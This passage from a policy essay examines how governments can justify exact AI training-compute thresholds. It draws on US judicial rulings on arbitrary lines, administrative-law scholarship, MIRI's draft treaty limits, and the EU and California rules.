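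The tools a treaty would need most, including secure meters on chips and cryptographic proofs of how much training took place, are the least mature. The review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared totals in the meantime by comparing the two counting methods. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, both of which matter most for undeclared runs, where the regulator has no reported figure to compare with a limit.

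## How can an exact threshold be defended?

A government that sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP has three choices to justify: having a limit at all, placing it nearer to 10^25 than to 10^23 or 10^27, and writing 10^25 instead of 9×10^24 or 2×10^25. An argument can justify one of these choices without justifying the others. For instance, developers need to know before training whether extra duties will apply, which is a reason to have a fixed limit but not to prefer any particular number.

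| Argument | Supports having a limit | Supports a rough range | Supports the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers need to know in advance whether a duty applies | Yes | No | No |
| Officials want to cover, or spare, today's leading models | No | Yes | No |
| A regulator has staff for only so many models | No | Yes | Only as far as forecasts allow |
| Overlooking a dangerous model costs more than an unnecessary check | No | Yes, a lower one | No |
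| People remember a round number and agree on it more easily | No | No | Yes, between otherwise equal values |

Roundness is the only argument that justifies an exact threshold, and it does so only once other reasons have narrowed the choice to values that are about equally good. Critics are therefore right that 10^25 is partly arbitrary. Judges have long argued over how much such arbitrariness matters, because many other laws also draw lines on a continuous scale.

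### Holmes and the five-year mortgage

A classic defence of such lines is a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky charged a tax of 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage, but exempted loans due within five years. A utility company with $18.8 million of thirty-year bonds had to pay about $37,600 and argued that the exemption was unconstitutional. The Court agreed, five to four.

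The majority complained that a loan due in 60 months was taxed while an otherwise identical loan due in 59 months was not. But it objected mainly to the exemption itself, reasoning that a shorter loan might justify a smaller tax but not a complete exemption. It would therefore have struck down the law even if the line had been at four or six years.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, so someone has to fix a point. The point looks arbitrary when seen on its own, and a slightly different one would have done nearly as well. He wrote that if a line is necessary and logic can't place it exactly, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

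Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed lines that the Court had already upheld. One law required inspections at mines with six workers but not five, and another set fire rules for hotels with 50 rooms but not 49. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir who received $10,001 kept about $99 less than one who received $10,000, because the higher rate applied to the whole amount. A compute threshold works the same way, since all the extra duties apply at once to a model just above 10^25 FLOP.

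Holmes argues that a line has to be drawn somewhere, and he leaves it to judges to decide what range is reasonable. His argument would defend a threshold of 10^25 just as well as one of 9×10^24 or 2×10^25.

### What a court asks of an agency

American courts expect more explanation from an agency than from a legislature. In the D.C. Circuit's *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001), long-distance telephone companies challenged thresholds that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set. The FCC capped what local telephone companies could charge for connecting long-distance calls. It planned to relax the caps in a metropolitan area in two stages, as competitors installed equipment in more of the local company's exchanges. For one group of services, the first stage began at 15 per cent of exchanges and the second at 50 per cent.

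The long-distance companies argued that installed equipment was a poor measure of competition and that the percentages were arbitrary. The judges accepted that the measure might be a poor guide to market share, but they upheld it as a reasonable proxy that officials could easily verify. On the percentages, they ruled that an agency doesn't have to find the best number "with pinpoint precision", but it does have to explain how the number relates to the problem, and the number has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness".

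The FCC had some evidence for its 15 per cent threshold. In the markets it examined, equipment in about 18 per cent of exchanges was associated with more than 2,000 miles of competing fibre. This evidence makes 15 per cent a sensible figure, but it would support 12 or 20 per cent about equally well.

Training compute is also an imperfect proxy that regulators chose partly because they can measure it. The European Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models would probably pass the same test, because officials published the models they had used and explained how the figure related to the AI Act. A threshold of 2×10^23 would probably pass too. An unexplained number might fail even if it were round, since the D.C. Circuit also held that an agency can't avoid review by calling its number a policy decision. European courts apply their own law, and no American court would review the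 limit in a draft treaty, so the ruling is a useful standard of reasonableness for those texts but can't be used to predict whether their limits would be upheld.

### When reasons run out

In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2015) argues that officials sometimes have a good reason to make a choice but no reason to prefer one option over another. He thinks this happens under genuine uncertainty, when they can't attach probabilities to the outcomes. In his view, courts should then let the choice stand, even if the agency made it by tossing a coin.

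One of his examples is the flat-tailed horned lizard. The US Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether it was a threatened species, but nobody knew how many there were. Both sides had rejected the old method of counting droppings, and a newer method had not yet produced reliable numbers. The Secretary found that the populations persisted, and an appeals court threw out that finding because the evidence did not support it. Vermeule replies that the opposite finding would have had no more support. This suggests that if a court could strike down either choice on the same ground, there may be no reasons left for choosing between them.

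The choice between 10^25 and 1.1×10^25 FLOP fits that description. Officials can, however, give reasons for choosing between 10^25 and 10^27, because those limits cover different models, affect different companies and allow very different amounts of spending. They can therefore use Vermeule's argument to defend an exact value, but only within a range they have justified in some other way.

One argument for coin tosses is that they leave no room for favouritism, and powers of ten share some of that advantage. A limit of 2.2×10^25 FLOP would narrowly exempt Mistral Large 2, whose training compute is estimated at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and critics would ask whether the company had lobbied for it. Officials who use only powers of ten have fewer chances to tailor a limit to one company, though they can still favour a whole group of companies by choosing 10^26 over 10^25.

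### Does this excuse careless choices?

Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, object that Vermeule starts his analysis too late, when the agency already lacks the information it needs. They want courts to ask why it lacks that information. In their view, many of his examples arose because an agency had designed or run its information-gathering badly. They argue that an agency facing uncertainty should make a provisional decision, learn from the results and revise it. Judges can assess that process even when they can't assess the number, for example by asking whether officials considered competing views and gave people a way to register dissent.

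Vermeule accepts part of this, and agrees with a ruling against the US National Park Service, which had allowed more cruise ships into Glacier Bay without carrying out inexpensive studies that would have clarified the harm. He also considers the worry that officials will plead uncertainty to hide political motives. He answers that officials can also lie about known risks, and that courts already have ways to expose this, such as demanding a formal record and replies to public comments. An agency that has to state openly that it has no further reasons for its choice also risks its reputation if the statement proves false.

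That is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but Kessler and Sabel have the better argument about the range. An AI regulator can require reports from developers above a low limit, test their models and see roughly where dangerous capabilities appear. After several years of this, a regulator that still offered an old number without explanation could hardly claim that it didn't know better. However, such evidence is very unlikely to distinguish 10^25 from 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Leading developers cover that gap in about three weeks when their compute grows fivefold a year.

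### Setting the limit low because nobody knows

Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and has inspectors monitor training from 10^22 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these figures. The Institute's governance team wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and writes that nobody knows how much compute building it would take.

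Researchers can predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute grows, assuming that algorithms and data stay the same. Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore sets the ban's threshold well below today's frontier, though it doesn't think current models are dangerous in the relevant sense.

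Several practical considerations also affect the figures:

- Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three a year, on the estimate the team uses. It expects a treaty to take one or two years, by which time 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 achieves today.
- Large training runs are easier to detect, which favours a higher limit. The team gave this little weight.
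- Hobbyists and people doing other kinds of computing shouldn't break the rules by accident. The team thinks 10^22 is high enough to avoid this.
- A limit that is too low would deprive the world of useful AI.

Sixteen H100 chips, the smallest cluster that the treaty would monitor, would take two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, or five years at 40 per cent utilisation. The team hopes that inspectors might notice such a long run, but admits that they probably can't monitor clusters of that size reliably.

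These reasons support a range of thresholds. The team notes that 10^24 is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24. A ban at 3×10^24 would also be below both, and one at 5×10^23 would still be far above what any hobbyist uses. The Institute calls the figures its best guess and says it isn't tied to them.

To justify an exact figure, negotiators would need probabilities that nobody has. Suppose they thought that a dangerous model would most likely need about 10^27 FLOP, with a 90 per cent chance that the true amount was between 10^24 and 10^30. If they accepted a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous model could be trained within the limit, they would set it at 10^24. Accepting a 10 per cent chance would put the limit at 4.6×10^24, and accepting only 1 per cent would put it at 5.7×10^22. The last two limits differ by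 a factor of 80. Moving the central guess by a factor of ten would move every limit by a factor of ten.

### How much caution is reasonable?

Vermeule disputes the common belief that uncertainty calls for worst-case assumptions. In the framework he uses, a decision-maker scores each option by

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

where α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. He argues that reason alone doesn't fix α. American law doesn't fix it either, according to *Thin Rationality Review*, an article he wrote with Jacob Gersen. The Supreme Court has consistently overruled judges who tried to make agencies assume the worst.

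Caution can also be a reason both for and against the same policy. Vermeule gives the example of climate policy, where a sudden cut in economic activity might prevent one catastrophe but cause another by provoking global conflict. A halt to AI development could likewise have a very bad worst case, such as a war over enforcement.

The Institute's argument doesn't require complete pessimism. Suppose a low limit has a worst outcome of −10 and a best outcome of 20, while a high limit has a worst outcome of −1,000 and a best outcome of 100. The low limit scores better for any α above about 0.075, so even a fairly optimistic government would choose it. A critic would have to dispute the outcomes, perhaps by arguing that a low limit could also end in disaster. But nobody can say how the outcomes differ between 10^24 and 2×10^24, so the formula can't justify choosing one over the other.

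When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, the replies were also about the range. One commenter warned that politicians might dismiss 10^24 because it is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The commenter thought that political feasibility had determined those thresholds more than safety analysis had, and that signs of doubt among regulators might strengthen the case for a stricter halt. A co-author agreed about the role of politics and said the team had concentrated on safety.

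Another commenter wanted enforceability to be central. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in little more than a day, and no inspector could prevent it. This is a serious objection to relying on a compute limit, because lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce just when the danger is greatest. Neither commenter asked why the ban should start at 10^24 rather than 2×10^24.

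### Room for exceptions and amendments

A threshold needs less justification if people can correct its mistakes than if it imposes a ban without exceptions. Providers can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk under Article 52 when they notify the Commission. The 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore only has to be a good guide for most models, and one harmless model above it doesn't discredit the rule.

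Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission can also consider criteria other than compute, including a model's number of parameters, energy consumption, test results and number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. The exact threshold matters less if officials can apply the rules to models on either side of it.

Erben and colleagues explain that Article 51(3) allows the threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators used with it, to be updated as technology develops. The Commission makes these changes by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than passing a new law. But this power does little to defend the threshold if officials don't use it, and the EU's number still dates from 2023.

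*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that every compute threshold come with a way to update it. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology assesses developments each year and recommends whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. President Biden's executive order let the Secretary of Commerce replace its initial compute threshold.

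Flexible rules can be abused, too. Kessler and Sabel favour agency guidance that officials can easily revise, but they cite the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo's finding that agencies sometimes use such guidance to avoid the normal procedure for changing policy. Agencies may also treat supposedly optional guidance as binding. The Commission's 10^23 threshold and its one-third rule for modified models are in guidelines that it can easily revise but that companies may feel obliged to follow.

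A limit relative to the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest training run, would need fewer amendments, but the choice of a tenth over an eighth would still be arbitrary. A rule that covers the 20 most advanced models is somewhat easier to defend, because a regulator can base the number on how many models its staff can supervise. But a developer would need to know its competitors' secret compute totals to predict whether its own model would be covered. Relative limits also work better for supervision than for banning a dangerous capability, because the capability doesn't become safer when other models overtake it.

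### Matching the threshold to its purpose

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides models into two groups and can only use something measurable.

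They recommend choosing a measure that suits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use revenue or the number of employees. One meant to prevent misuse could use tests of dangerous capabilities, and one meant to address widespread disruption could use the number of users. They also consider when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute is known earlier than test results, which come only after training, and user numbers, which come only after release.

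Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against using compute alone and would use it at most as an initial filter. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace compute with another measure, because raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 wouldn't help if compute no longer corresponded to risk. They are sceptical of general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential models. SB 53, enacted three months later, combines compute with a revenue test.

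### Would a more precise figure persuade better?

Psychologists have found that people treat precise numbers as a sign of knowledge. In *Precise Offers Are Potent Anchors* (2013), Mason, Lee and colleagues found that negotiators stayed closer to a precise opening offer than to a round one, partly because they assumed that the person making it was better informed. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people also take precision as a sign of a speaker's confidence.

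People also expect an estimate to be more accurate when the speaker gives it in finer units, according to *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012). The effect disappeared when participants doubted that the speaker was following the normal rules of cooperative conversation.

A limit of 1.3×10^25 FLOP might therefore look better researched than 10^25. The results on opening offers also count against Schelling's view that an oddly precise price invites haggling. But these experiments didn't test legal limits, and governments negotiating over AI would probably ask where the 1.3 came from, since they have technical advisers and reasons to distrust each other.

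An exact threshold with no calculation behind it would be false precision. Vermeule warns that agencies sometimes present a guess as a calculation to give it "a false patina of scientific determinacy". A round number is less misleading because people tend to hear it as approximate, but opponents can more easily say that officials made it up.

In a review of Vermeule's article for the legal website Jotwell, Richard Murphy (2015) wondered whether pretending to have a reason for everything might have benefits that would be lost with candour. Companies might be less willing to obey a limit if the people who set it admitted that a slightly different one would have worked equally well. For compute thresholds, though, the pretence would be hard to maintain because any developer can ask for the calculation.

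A figure that isn't round can be defended honestly and persuasively if it comes from a simple rule. The EU's Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is about a tenth of the population. SB 1047's limit of 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning was 30 per cent of its main threshold. Readers can check the arithmetic behind both figures, although they may still question the choice of a tenth or 30 per cent.

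Officials who prefer a round limit can also publish their reasoning. The Commission could have written that its example models supported any threshold from about 7×10^22 to 2×10^23 FLOP, and that it chose 10^23 because the number was simple and covered most of those models. Critics could then dispute the range, and the Commission wouldn't have to pretend that the evidence had produced the exact number.
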